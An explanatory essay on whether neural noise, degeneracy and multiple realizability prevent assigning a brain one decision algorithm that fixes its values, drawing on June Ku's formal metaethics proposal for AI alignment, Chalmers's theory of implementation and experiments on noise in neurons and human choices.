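# Neural noise, degeneracy and multiple realizability: can a brain be assigned one decision algorithm that fixes its values?

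## What does it mean to derive a person's values from the algorithm the brain runs?

Decision theory describes a person making a choice in terms of what they believe and what they want. A utility function represents those wants by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. Under the orthodox theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value by that person's own standards. Suppose Ana values tea at 10 and coffee at 4. She has to choose between two covered cups labelled "tea" and "coffee", and she is 90% sure the labels are right. The cup labelled "tea" is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 to her and the other is worth 4.6, so she takes the first.

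Ben takes the same cup. He values coffee at 10 and tea at 4, but he is 90% sure that somebody has swapped the labels, so his expected values are also 9.4 and 4.6. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell that the two have opposite tastes. Because the difference is in their heads, some proposals would work out which *decision algorithm* a person's brain runs and derive the person's values from it. A decision algorithm is a formal description of how beliefs, preferences and inputs produce choices and new internal states.

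Deriving a person's values from the algorithm their brain runs is harder than it sounds, for three reasons. Neural activity varies in ways that the variables in a given description don't account for (neural noise). Structurally different circuits can produce the same output (degeneracy). Relevantly different physical kinds may carry out the same mental function (multiple realization), possibly within a single brain. How much these matter depends on what it takes for a brain to run an algorithm.

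### June Ku's proposal

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) is an unusually detailed proposal of this kind. Ku wanted an ethical goal function for AI, meaning a formal statement of what a very capable system ought to pursue, built from the values of actual people. She wrote the proposal as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. It assumes an infinitely powerful computer and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. No existing machine could run the program on a brain, but these assumptions separate the question of what a person's values are from the question of how anyone would measure them.

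Ku's forum post *Chalmers on Computation* describes the plan as a chain of reductions. Facts about ethics reduce to facts about our decision algorithms. Those reduce to computations that a physical system implements, in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense of the term. The computations reduce in turn to physical processes, which Ku represents with causal models of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model is a set of variables with rules that fix each variable's value from its direct causes.

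*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, late 2019) defines a brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies several criteria. It must have the mathematical form of a decision algorithm, with parts that represent credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. There must also be an implementation function, which maps each brain state to a state of the algorithm, under which two procedures always give the same result: letting the brain run and then mapping its new state, or mapping its starting state and then applying the algorithm's rule. For example, if a brain state maps to "prefers tea, sees tea and coffee", and the algorithm goes from there to "takes tea", then the brain must go on to a state that maps to "takes tea".

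The remaining desiderata are for choosing among the algorithms that get this far. The algorithm should greatly compress the brain's causal transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next. A description as long as the full table of brain transitions would be accurate but explain nothing. The algorithm should also be probabilistically coherent, including with the causal models it represents. For example, someone who holds that rain always wets the street would be incoherent if they were 90% confident of rain and 20% confident of a wet street. The algorithm should be instrumentally rational, making choices that serve its utility function given its beliefs. Finally, it should be ambitious, accounting for as much of the brain as possible. Otherwise, an algorithm could easily be short and coherent by covering one habit and ignoring everything else.

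Agreement between the two routes either holds or fails, but compression, coherence, rationality and ambition come in degrees and can conflict. Suppose a man prefers tea but reaches for coffee out of habit. An algorithm that gives him a taste for coffee is short and makes him look perfectly rational. An algorithm that gives him a taste for tea plus an interfering habit is longer and makes him look less rational, but it also explains his irritation when he notices he has coffee. The longer algorithm scores higher on ambition. How much irritation it takes to outweigh the extra length depends on how the criteria are weighted.

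Ku derives a person's values from the brain's *rational utility function*, rather than from the utility function that the chosen algorithm already contains. The rational utility function is the one the algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions, without its values changing for other reasons, such as noise. "Optimal" here refers to higher-order decisions, which are decisions about what to value or how to decide. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order preference) but also want to be rid of that desire (a higher-order preference). Ku's construction uses the values that the higher-order preference would lead to. She stays officially neutral on what people's higher-order criteria are.

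Ku first tried to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for that. Her final version simulates every way the agent could continue from here and combines the utility functions of these continuations into one. It does this with a social welfare function, a rule economists use to merge many people's preferences into a single ranking. A continuation gets more weight if it is more likely, if its prescriptions are more optimal, and if the agent in it is still recognizably the same agent. Ku then translates the result from the brain's own concepts into the things in the world they refer to, which makes different people's values comparable, and applies a social welfare function again, this time across people.

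All of these later steps start from the algorithm, so if two algorithms tied for best, the steps would not yield a single set of values unless both algorithms led to the same values.

### When does a physical system run an algorithm?

An algorithm is an abstract object. *Computational Implementation* (2016) points out that computational models have no location in space or time and take no part in causal interactions, so any claim that a physical thing computes needs a relation connecting that thing to a model. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, holds that for this relation to hold, the system's causal structure has to mirror the computation's formal structure.

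He spells this out for a finite-state automaton, one of the simplest kinds of computing machine. It has a finite set of internal states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that in state S with input I, it goes to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system P implements an automaton M when some mapping f from P's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of M satisfies a condition for every rule of M. For the rule above, the condition is that whenever P is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

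Below, s is a *physical state*, S is a *formal state*, and f is the *implementation mapping*. An *attribution* is the claim that a given brain runs a given algorithm under a given mapping.

The words "every" and "reliably" matter most because they make the definition depend on what a system would do. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses this requirement to answer Hilary Putnam's claim that any ordinary physical system runs any automaton. If the system were in state A, however it got there, it would have to go on to state B, and the same must hold for formal states that the system never visits. It is not enough that B has followed A each time A occurred. This requirement suits a theory of values, since a person's preference for tea is largely a fact about what the person would take if someone offered.

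Chalmers requires the transition to happen "in all (or perhaps most) situations" in which the system is in the relevant state, whereas Ku's two routes must always agree. The stricter reading can be called the *exact criterion*, which requires the mapping to mirror every transition of the algorithm without exception.

The states of a finite-state automaton have no internal structure, which makes it a poor model of a mind. Chalmers therefore uses combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components, [S¹, S², S³, ...], each with its own set of possible values. The rules determine each component's new value from the whole previous list and the input. To implement such an automaton, a system must divide into parts, most naturally distinct physical regions, and the states of each part must map onto the values of one component. A decision algorithm that keeps credences separate from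 preferences has this structure. Accidental implementation is very unlikely because the structure places so many constraints on a system's transitions. Chalmers counts at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for an automaton with 1,000 components of ten values each.

### A toy agent

A small example makes the exact criterion easy to check. Suppose an agent's brain has four possible physical states, p1, p2, q1 and q2, and one possible input, an offer of tea or coffee. The candidate algorithm has two formal states, "favours tea" and "favours coffee", and two rules. An agent that favours tea takes tea and still favours it afterwards, and an agent that favours coffee takes coffee and still favours it afterwards. The mapping sends p1 and p2 to "favours tea", and q1 and q2 to "favours coffee". Each physical state causes the matching choice, and then the brain moves to the other state in the same pair.

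| Physical state | Formal state under f | What the brain does on an offer | What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | favours tea | takes tea, moves to p2 | take tea, still favour tea | holds, since f(p2) = favours tea |
| p2 | favours tea | takes tea, moves to p1 | take tea, still favour tea | holds, since f(p1) = favours tea |
| q1 | favours coffee | takes coffee, moves to q2 | take coffee, still favour coffee | holds, since f(q2) = favours coffee |
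| q2 | favours coffee | takes coffee, moves to q1 | take coffee, still favour coffee | holds, since f(q1) = favours coffee |

All four lines hold, so the agent runs the algorithm under this mapping. An agent that starts in p1 never visits q1 or q2, but the last two lines still count because they describe what it would do there. If any line fails, the agent does not run the algorithm under this mapping. Suppose p2 led to q1 instead of p1. The rule for "favours tea" requires a next state that also favours tea, but f(q1) is "favours coffee", so the line for p2 would fail.

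The toy agent has no higher-order preferences and almost no beliefs, and it cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. It can still show where a mapping holds and where it fails.

### Three relations that are easy to confuse

The toy agent already has two physical states for each formal one. Chalmers's mapping allows this because it can send any number of physical states to the same formal state, so the physical counterpart of "favours tea" is the set {p1, p2}. A brain in which a thousand firing patterns all amounted to favouring tea would satisfy the exact criterion as well as a brain with only one, provided that each pattern led to the state the rule requires. The fact that many physical conditions stand for one mental state is therefore not, by itself, evidence against a single algorithm.

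Different systems sometimes produce the same behaviour with different algorithms. Ana and Ben took the same cup for opposite reasons, and would keep doing so if neither learned anything new about the labels. A simpler example is a pair of machines, one of which stores the word "tea" and reads it out, while the other stores two numbers, compares them and names the drink with the larger one. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which algorithm a system runs, but one who can open the system up often can. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, describes this as the advantage of computational theories of mind over behaviourism, because they also take into account the internal organization between input and output.

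A third relation, in which one brain satisfies the criterion for many algorithms, is awkward for anyone in Ku's position. Examining the brain's internals does not single out one algorithm, because all of them are true of those internals. The toy agent, for example, runs the two-state algorithm, a four-state one in which p1, p2, q1 and q2 each have their own formal state, and two three-state ones that split one pair and merge the other. Each passes the line-by-line check above. If "takes tea" and "takes coffee" count as the same output, "takes a drink", the agent also runs a one-state algorithm whose only rule is to take a drink when offered.

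These extra algorithms are closely related, each one a finer or coarser version of another. Shagrir's example, from a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, produces algorithms that are not related in this way. An electrical component has two input channels. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, under 2.5 volts if both are under 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If "1" means more than 5 volts and "0" means anything less, the component is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "1" means 2.5 volts or more, the same component is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings are consistent, and both mirror the component's causal behaviour in the way that Chalmers requires. The problem remains in larger systems. A chain of these components is both a chain of ANDs and a chain of ORs, and if a second kind of component is included,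 a chain of four ANDs can also be an alternating series of AND and OR. Shagrir has no mathematical proof that this extends to automata as complex as a mind, but nothing in the construction obviously prevents it.

Chalmers accepts that one system can implement many computations. A desktop computer runs a text editor, a clock and any number of sub-computations of both, and he writes that there is in general "no canonical mapping" from an object to *the* computation it performs. This does little harm to his own theory, which has to determine whether a system implements a given computation, because that question still has an objective answer. Ku has the harder task of getting from a brain to one algorithm, and the definition of implementation is not enough for that on its own.

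This is why the other desiderata are needed, and they do fairly well on the toy agent. The one-state algorithm is the shortest, but it does badly on ambition because it leaves the difference between tea and coffee unexplained. The four-state algorithm needs four rules and compresses nothing. The two-state algorithm looks like the natural winner because its two rules are enough to predict every choice. But choosing it assumes that tracking the difference between p1 and p2 is not worth two more rules, which is easy to accept when that difference never affects a choice.

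### One algorithm, or one set of values?

The demand for a *unique* algorithm could mean two things. The stronger is that only one algorithm fits, apart from differences in the names of its internal states. Such an algorithm is *unique up to relabelling*. For example, writing X for "favours tea" and Y for "favours coffee" throughout the toy agent's rules would not create a second algorithm by any sensible standard. The outputs "takes tea" and "takes coffee" cannot be swapped, since they stand for different things in the world.

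The weaker meaning allows several algorithms to fit if they agree about what the person values. That would be enough for Ku's purpose. The two-state, three-state and four-state algorithms for the toy agent are different automata, but under all of them an agent in p1 or p2 prefers tea.

Two algorithms can agree about values only in part. Ku's outline first used rankings of outcomes, but a commenter pointed out that a ranking does not determine whether someone would prefer the middle outcome for certain or a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. Suppose one algorithm assigns utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 to coffee, tea and hot chocolate, and another assigns 0, 0.6 and 1. Both rank the drinks the same way, but an even gamble between coffee and hot chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5 under either, so the first algorithm takes the gamble and the second takes the tea. Ku agreed that the preferences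 would have to range over lotteries, or probability distributions across outcomes. Two algorithms therefore agree in full only if they would make the same choice among every set of lotteries. Ku's construction also asks where a person's higher-order preferences would lead, so two algorithms that agree about today's drinks might still disagree later.

Shagrir's gate also shows how easily one can get several algorithms by changing the description. His two readings differ only in what counts as a "1". The philosopher Matthias Scheutz, whose proposal Shagrir discusses, would block some of this by tying implementation to a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already has its own way of grouping physical states. Something similar is needed before anyone can attribute multiple algorithms to noise, degeneracy or multiple realization rather than to the choice of description.

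So suppose we hold three things fixed. The first is the boundary of the brain, meaning which tissue belongs to the system and which signals count as its inputs and outputs. The second is the grain of description, or how finely the description divides physical and formal states. Chalmers thinks the right level for the brain is probably neurons or higher, while Ku's causal models leave the level open. The third is the meaning of the variables, that is, what a given voltage or firing rate stands for and which movements count as taking tea. In the toy agent, fixing the grain so that formal states differ only when they lead to different choices rules out the three-state and four-state algorithms and leaves one. If more than one algorithm still fits a real brain under these restrictions, the cause must be variation that the variables miss, different structures that yield the same output, or a single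 function with several *realizers*, the physical states or processes that carry it out.

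## How noisy are neurons, and how much of the noise reaches a choice?

If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture a hundred times, a neuron in its visual cortex will respond a little differently each time. The number and timing of its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another, change from trial to trial. Some of this variation comes from random events inside neurons. Some may be an orderly response to something the experimenter didn't record, such as how alert the animal was. In a description that includes only the picture and the spikes, all of this variation is neural noise.

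Neuroscientists often measure the variation with the Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its average. A neuron that fired exactly ten spikes on every trial would have a Fano factor of 0. If spikes arrive at random moments at a steady average rate, which is called a Poisson process, the Fano factor is 1. A Poisson neuron averaging ten spikes would fire between about 7 and 13 on most trials. Some neurons in the cortex have Fano factors of 1 or more and others are close to 0, often in the same region. A neuron's Fano factor can also change with the stimulus.

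### Noise inside neurons and at synapses

Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in a neuron's membrane that open to let charged particles through. Heat makes these channels open and close partly at random. Spikes travel along a fibre called the axon. A squid's giant axon can be a millimetre wide and has so many channels that their fluctuations average out. The axons that make most of the local connections in the cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres wide. In axons thinner than that, a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, these stray spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless for communication, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that wide.

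More often, channel noise changes when a spike arrives. Researchers simulated sending the same signal 60 times down an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, with a million channels opening and closing at random. Arrival times at the far end differed by about a millisecond. Even in very thin axons, under 3% of spikes failed.

A whole neuron can still be very reliable. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (2013) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons outside the living brain. The neurons fired at the same moments each time, to within a millisecond, and deterministic models predicted their responses accurately.

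Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are less dependable. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse may not release a packet of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (2020) gives the average probability of release as 0.2 to 0.8, with living brains probably towards the low end. Some connections are more reliable, and among neurons in one layer of the cat's visual cortex, the probability in tissue slices was 0.69 to 0.98. At a probability of 0.2, ten spikes arriving together at ten synapses cause two releases on average, and usually between zero and four. Even when a synapse releases transmitter, the size of the response typically varies by more than 20% of its average, partly because packets hold different amounts of transmitter and open at different places along the synapse.

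*Neural variability, or lack thereof* argues that most of this noise probably averages out, because synapses fail largely independently and a neuron adds up many of them. With a thousand active synapses and a release probability of 0.2, for example, the average number of releases is 200 and the standard deviation is only about 13, or 6% of the average. But a neuron just below its firing threshold may need only a little more input, so a variation of that size can determine whether it fires.

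*A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017) ranks random synaptic input as the largest source of unpredictable fluctuation in a cortical neuron and channel noise as the second. The ranking doesn't show how much of the synaptic input is truly random, since much of it consists of spikes from other neurons, which may be responding to something in particular.

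### What one extra spike does

These small disturbances die out in a network where one extra spike leads to less than one further spike on average, and grow in a network where it leads to more than one. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated this average in the rat barrel cortex, which handles touch signals from the whiskers.

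London and colleagues calculated that one extra spike causes about 28 further spikes. They couldn't count them directly, since nobody could record from all of a neuron's targets at once. They inserted electrodes into 40 neurons in anaesthetized rats, one at a time, and injected tiny pulses of current that imitated synaptic input. The chance of an extra spike in the next 5 milliseconds rose by 0.061 per picocoulomb of charge. In earlier recordings, a neuron received about 0.31 picocoulombs from one spike in a connected neuron, so one incoming spike raises the receiving neuron's chance of firing by 0.061 × 0.31, or about 0.019. A cortical neuron connects to about 1,500 others, and 1,500 × 0.019 is about 28.

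The estimate of 28 has a margin of error of 13 either way, and the number of connections alone could be off by a third. But the argument holds as long as the true figure is well above 1, and even the low end of the estimate is 15. If each of the 28 spikes led to 28 more, there would be 17 million after five rounds. The growth stops long before that because extra spikes also reach inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons, and the extra and missing spikes begin to cancel out.

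London and colleagues also tested the estimate more directly. They triggered single spikes in ten neurons, using 13,000 pulses in total, while recording nearby neurons with a 16-site probe. Their estimate implied that the neighbours' average firing rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. It rose by 0.03 to 0.065 over the first 10 to 20 milliseconds.

Calculations from the rate of amplification indicate that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. A neuron could time a spike to the millisecond only if its voltage jumped sharply enough to stand out from these fluctuations, and such jumps occurred at most about once every three hours per neuron.

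London and colleagues conclude that, because every spike changes the whole network, individual spikes probably don't carry messages. Activity has an upper limit, so differences can't grow in every direction at once, and where some grow others must shrink. Information about which spike started a disturbance is therefore quickly lost. They infer that the cortex probably uses a rate code, in which the average firing rate of a large population carries the information. If they are right, a description of the brain in terms of average firing rates could ignore most noise in individual spikes.

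London and colleagues warn that sharp voltage jumps may be more common in awake animals, which could weaken their argument about rate coding. They also assume that a neuron simply adds up its inputs. In tissue slices, however, precisely timed input to one branch of a neuron can produce a precisely timed spike without a large voltage jump in the cell body.

Newer evidence challenges the claim that a disturbance's starting point can't be recovered from the network's activity. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (January 2026), researchers used light to add spikes to single neurons in awake, resting mice. The 2025 preprint of the paper reports 16 experiments in six mice, with 100 to 300 nearby neurons recorded in each experiment. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of these neurons fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. The researchers could work out from the response where the extra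 spikes had started, despite large fluctuations in ongoing activity.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The mice were awake and each flash of light lasted 100 milliseconds, whereas London's rats were under anaesthesia and the disturbance was a single spike. It might also be possible to identify a disturbance's origin for a tenth of a second but not afterwards. Still, London and colleagues' description of these fluctuations as "pure noise" now seems too strong for the early part of the response.

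The cortex can respond reliably even when it amplifies noise. In a detailed simulation of rat cortex described in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), random transmitter release made the network's activity diverge chaotically from one run to the next, but external input could make its responses reliable again.

It is also unclear whether a single neuron's spikes can change what an animal does. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing* (2018) cites one study in which several dozen neurons had to be active together to drive a mouse's behaviour in a task. It also cites studies in which stimulating one neuron moved a rat's whiskers or drew a behavioural response to touch.

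### From neurons to choices

A choice normally depends on many neurons, which makes noise in any one of them less important. If a decision pools 100 neurons, their combined signal is 100 times that of one neuron, but their combined noise is only 10 times as large if each neuron's noise is independent. Noise that the neurons share grows as fast as the signal, so pooling doesn't help. Shared noise is common in brain areas that are more processing steps away from the senses.

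To measure how much noise reaches a choice, researchers need a task in which they can calculate the best choice. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) used a card game in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. Participants saw 2 to 16 "cards", each a tilted pattern, at about three per second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. The tilts in each deck varied widely around a typical angle, so a single card was weak evidence. An ideal player would work out how strongly each card favours each deck, add up the evidence and pick the deck with the highest total.

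People did worse than the ideal player, and their errors could have come from three kinds of noise. Sensory noise would make them misperceive a card's tilt. Computational noise would make them misjudge what a card implies or add up the evidence imprecisely. Response noise would make them sometimes pick a deck other than the one with the highest total. The number of cards helps to separate response noise from the other two, because sensory and computational noise enter with every card, while response noise enters only once, at the end.

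| Source of error | What it predicts | What Drugowitsch and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory noise | Variability grows with each card, and eyesight is equally good with two decks and three | To explain the errors, people would have to misjudge tilts by about 19 degrees with two decks and 23 with three |
| Computational noise | Variability grows with each card | This model fitted far better than the other two |
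| Response noise | Variability stays the same however many cards there are | Variability grew almost in a straight line with the number of cards |

A second experiment measured sensory noise separately by having 17 new participants classify only the last card on some trials. Their threshold for telling tilts apart was about 2.4 degrees. It would have to be about 21 degrees for sensory noise to explain their choices about whole sequences. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how people combined the evidence.

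Drugowitsch and colleagues then divided this part of the shortfall in two. About a third came from systematic departures from ideal inference, such as giving some evidence too much weight, which would lead a person to make the same mistake whenever the same cards came up. The other two-thirds came from imprecision, which no systematic departure could explain. That is two-thirds of the gap between people and the ideal player, not two-thirds of all choices, and on easy sequences people mostly chose correctly. Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated that people lost 30% of the information in each card to imprecision.

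Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, found a gap of similar origin in a related task. Their 29 participants chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 87% for an ideal player with the same sensory errors. The ten-point gap reflects systematic mistakes as well as imprecision, so it is an upper limit on the accuracy they lost to computational noise.

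The proportions also depend on the task. When people combine information from two senses, researchers can often predict how much the answers will vary from how much they vary with each sense alone, treating the variation as independent noise. This suggests that most of the variability in simple perceptual tasks is sensory noise. For learning from rewards, *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) separates noise in updating each option's estimated value from randomness in choosing between options. In volatile conditions, participants chose more randomly but learned more precisely, so the amount of noise and its split between these two sources cannot both be fixed.

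Recent work has not replaced the two-thirds figure but has made its interpretation less certain. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) reviews the card experiment and accepts that computational noise could explain almost all the deviations from the ideal player, but adds that deterministic calculations might explain the same inefficiencies.

### Wrong rules and missing variables

Suppose a café gets Ana's order wrong on one day in ten, by chance. Ana believes that every mistake means the café has new staff, so she goes elsewhere for a week each time. Her choices look erratic to an observer who knows how good the café is, but she is following a fixed rule based on a false belief. Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the variability in people's choices comes from systematic deviations from ideal inference like hers.

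There is some evidence of mistaken beliefs of this sort. *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* (2015) fitted a model to choices about ambiguous stimuli. In the best fit, the noise was greater than subjects assumed, so they in effect trusted what they saw too much. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), participants learned from wins and losses in blocks that differed in how often the underlying odds changed and how much outcomes varied at random around those odds. An ideal learner would react more strongly to each outcome when the odds change often, and less strongly when outcomes are noisy. Participants made the first adjustment but not, overall, the second. When the odds were stable, they reacted more strongly to noisier outcomes, although the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.031).

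A wrong rule and an imprecise calculation can occur together, and a researcher who tests for only one will find the one they tested for. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) therefore recommends comparing ideal and simpler strategies, each with and without computational imprecision.

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (2022) shows one way to look for hidden rules. Participants judged which jar a set of balls came from. Different sets can favour a jar equally strongly, so if people consistently respond differently to two such sets, the difference can't be random. The researchers counted this variability separately from pure noise.

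Choices that vary when the evidence is the same may still follow a rule that depends on something besides that evidence. Participants in the card experiment slightly favored whichever deck had been correct on the previous trial. An observer who looked only at the current cards would count that as noise. Switching strategies halfway through or randomizing on purpose would also look like noise to that observer. Conversely, noise in judging the value of a gamble can look like a dislike of risk.

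Movement can play the same role in animal experiments. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of mice that moved their own whiskers to feel for objects. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds-long periods after a whisker touched something. Without a record of the whiskers, most of this activity would seem to come at unpredictable times. Once Hires and colleagues took touch into account, the responses varied less than a Poisson process would, and often as little as is mathematically possible. (A neuron can't fire half a spike, so one that averages 1.5 spikes must vary a little.)

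This result is from the same brain area that London and colleagues studied, but in a different species and under very different conditions. It concerns neurons in layer 4, which receive touch signals early, while they took most of their measurements in layer 5. They expected precise timing in the first sweep of activity after a rapidly changing stimulus, and their argument for noise was about slower stimuli and later stages of processing. Decisions about what to drink are presumably closer to those later stages, where there is less reason to expect that tracking a few more movements would remove most of the variability.

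### Three kinds of apparent randomness

Suppose the toy agent that favours tea takes coffee on one offer in ten. There are at least three possible explanations.

- **Irreducible randomness.** An ion channel sometimes opens at the wrong moment and tips the choice, and nothing about the agent or its surroundings beforehand determines whether that will happen.
- **Deterministic but unpredictable dynamics.** The exact voltages in the agent's brain fully determine each choice, but a difference too small for anyone to measure can change the outcome.
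- **A coarse description.** The agent takes coffee whenever it has slept badly, and the description has no variable for sleep.

An observer who only counts drinks sees nine teas and one coffee in every case.

The third explanation is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can add the missing variable and see whether the variation shrinks, as Hires and colleagues did with touch. Any variation the new variable explains was never random, but the rest may depend on a variable the experimenter hasn't included. The remaining variation is therefore an upper limit on how much is random, and adding variables can only lower that limit.

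It is much harder to separate irreducible randomness from deterministic dynamics, and spike statistics can't settle the question. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011), a simulated network of neurons that fire deterministically produced spike trains very similar to Poisson processes, with Fano factors of about 1.4, even in a period when the network received no external noise. A neuron that looks random may therefore be deterministic. The ideal test would be to return a brain to exactly the same state and see whether it does the same thing again, which is possible in a simulation but not in a living animal.

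London's experiment shows that the cortex amplifies small disturbances, and ion channels and synapses produce plenty of them. Neither finding establishes that the disturbances are fundamentally random. The best candidates for fundamental randomness are in the senses, because light arrives in photons and quantum mechanics governs when the eye absorbs one. Channel noise and transmitter release come largely from the jostling of molecules, and recordings from neurons can't settle whether that jostling is random or only too complicated to follow.

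Experiments on choices are even further from an answer. The card game can show that most errors arise while people combine evidence and that a fixed rule doesn't explain all of them, but not whether a particular error came from a failed synapse, chaotic activity or a moment of inattention.

The difference matters for a proposal like Ku's, which assumes a complete low-level causal model of the brain. Such a model would include sleep, attention and exact voltages as variables, so variability that comes from a coarse description or unpredictable dynamics would not count as noise. Only irreducible randomness would, and nobody has measured how much of that reaches a choice.

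## Does noise defeat an exact mapping from brain states to an algorithm?

The exact criterion allows no exceptions, so whether a brain has any noise matters more than how much it has. The argument against an exact mapping has three premises.

1. A brain implements an algorithm exactly only if every rule of the algorithm holds for every physical state that the mapping sends to the rule's starting state.
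2. An algorithm that attributes preferences to a person must have states such as "favours tea", and being in one of them must make a difference to what the person chooses.
3. If a group of physical states is broad enough to count as "favours tea", some states in the group will not lead to the matching choice with certainty.

It follows that no brain exactly implements an algorithm that attributes preferences.

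The first premise only restates the criterion. The third is an empirical claim with some support from the card game, where people made errors that no fixed rule about the cards explained. It is also a very modest claim, because one physical state with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the wrong drink is enough to make it true, even if the brain never enters that state.

Suppose each of the toy agent's four states now causes the matching choice with probability 0.9 and the other choice with probability 0.1. The agent then still moves to the other state in the same pair. Its tastes are stable, but all four lines of the check fail because each rule allows only one drink. The three-state and four-state algorithms fail for the same reason.

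Trivial algorithms still pass, since, as Chalmers points out, every physical system implements the automaton with a single internal state. The toy agent still runs its one-state algorithm, "when offered a drink, take one". It also implements an algorithm with two states called "favours tea" and "favours coffee", where in either state the agent takes a drink and stays in that state. Swapping the two names would change nothing about what the agent does. The second premise is meant to exclude algorithms like this one.

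Ku's proposal has no such premise. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires two routes to agree. If that agreement is a strict test, a noisy brain could fail it under every informative algorithm and pass it under an empty one with very coarse outputs. An empty algorithm could have a flat utility function, which assigns the same number to every outcome. It would have the right mathematical form, and any choice would count as rational. The ambition criterion would count against such an algorithm, but it applies only to algorithms that have passed the test.

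Ku mentions noise as one of the things that can distort a person's values over time, but not as a problem for the test. In a comment under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she writes that "we aim for" explanations that are isomorphic (structurally identical) to the brain's processes, as well as coherent, rational and parsimonious. "Aim for" could mean that a close match is enough to pass the test.

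### How errors compound

If each step of an algorithm is carried out correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, a run of *n* steps contains no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 steps and about 0.00004 for 1,000. The toy agent, with a reliability of 0.9, has only a 0.35 chance of getting through ten offers without an error. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error, an agent would need a reliability of about 0.99999 per step.

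These numbers also undermine the weaker claim that the brain followed the algorithm on this occasion, even if it wouldn't always, because a noisy brain probably wouldn't match the algorithm's states for long. Chalmers calls the sequence of states from a single run a "trace" of the algorithm, and he thinks that matching a trace is far too little for implementation anyway.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the agent makes all its errors on the one day in a hundred when it hasn't slept, its average reliability could still be 99%, but the other 99 days would contain no errors, however many steps each day had.

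The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. Suppose one agent always favours tea but picks up the wrong cup 1% of the time. After 100 offers, it has taken about 99 teas and still favours tea. A second agent always takes the drink it favours, but at each step there is a 1% chance that its favourite switches to the other drink. After 100 steps, the chance that it favours its original drink is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 57%. After 1,000 steps, its original taste is almost no guide to its current one.

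Neither agent meets the exact criterion for the rule "an agent that favours tea takes tea and still favours it". But the first agent has a stable preference for tea and the second doesn't, so failing the exact criterion is poor evidence that an agent lacks preferences. A useful criterion would have to distinguish these two cases.

### Do the rules only have to hold in most situations?

Chalmers allows for some exceptions with the phrase "or perhaps most". He also considers excluding extraordinary environmental circumstances. That would cover a fire alarm that goes off as Ana reaches for her tea, but not a synapse that fails to release transmitter, because such failures are common.

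"Most" would cover the synapse, but the mapping would no longer be exact. It also leaves open which cases the majority is taken over. Suppose that when the toy agent is offered a drink, it is in p1 or p2 80% of the time and in q1 or q2 the other 20%. Overall, it takes tea 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If a rule only has to hold in most situations for a whole group of physical states, an algorithm with one state, "favours tea", passes. The two-state algorithm also passes, but the two algorithms assign the agent different preferences when it is in q1.

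Chalmers can avoid this by applying "most" to each physical state separately, which is how his definition reads. The one-state algorithm would then fail, because an agent in q1 takes tea only 10% of the time. But the result can still depend on what counts as "most". If p2 led to tea only 60% of the time, the two-state algorithm would pass if "most" meant more than half but fail if it meant at least three-quarters.

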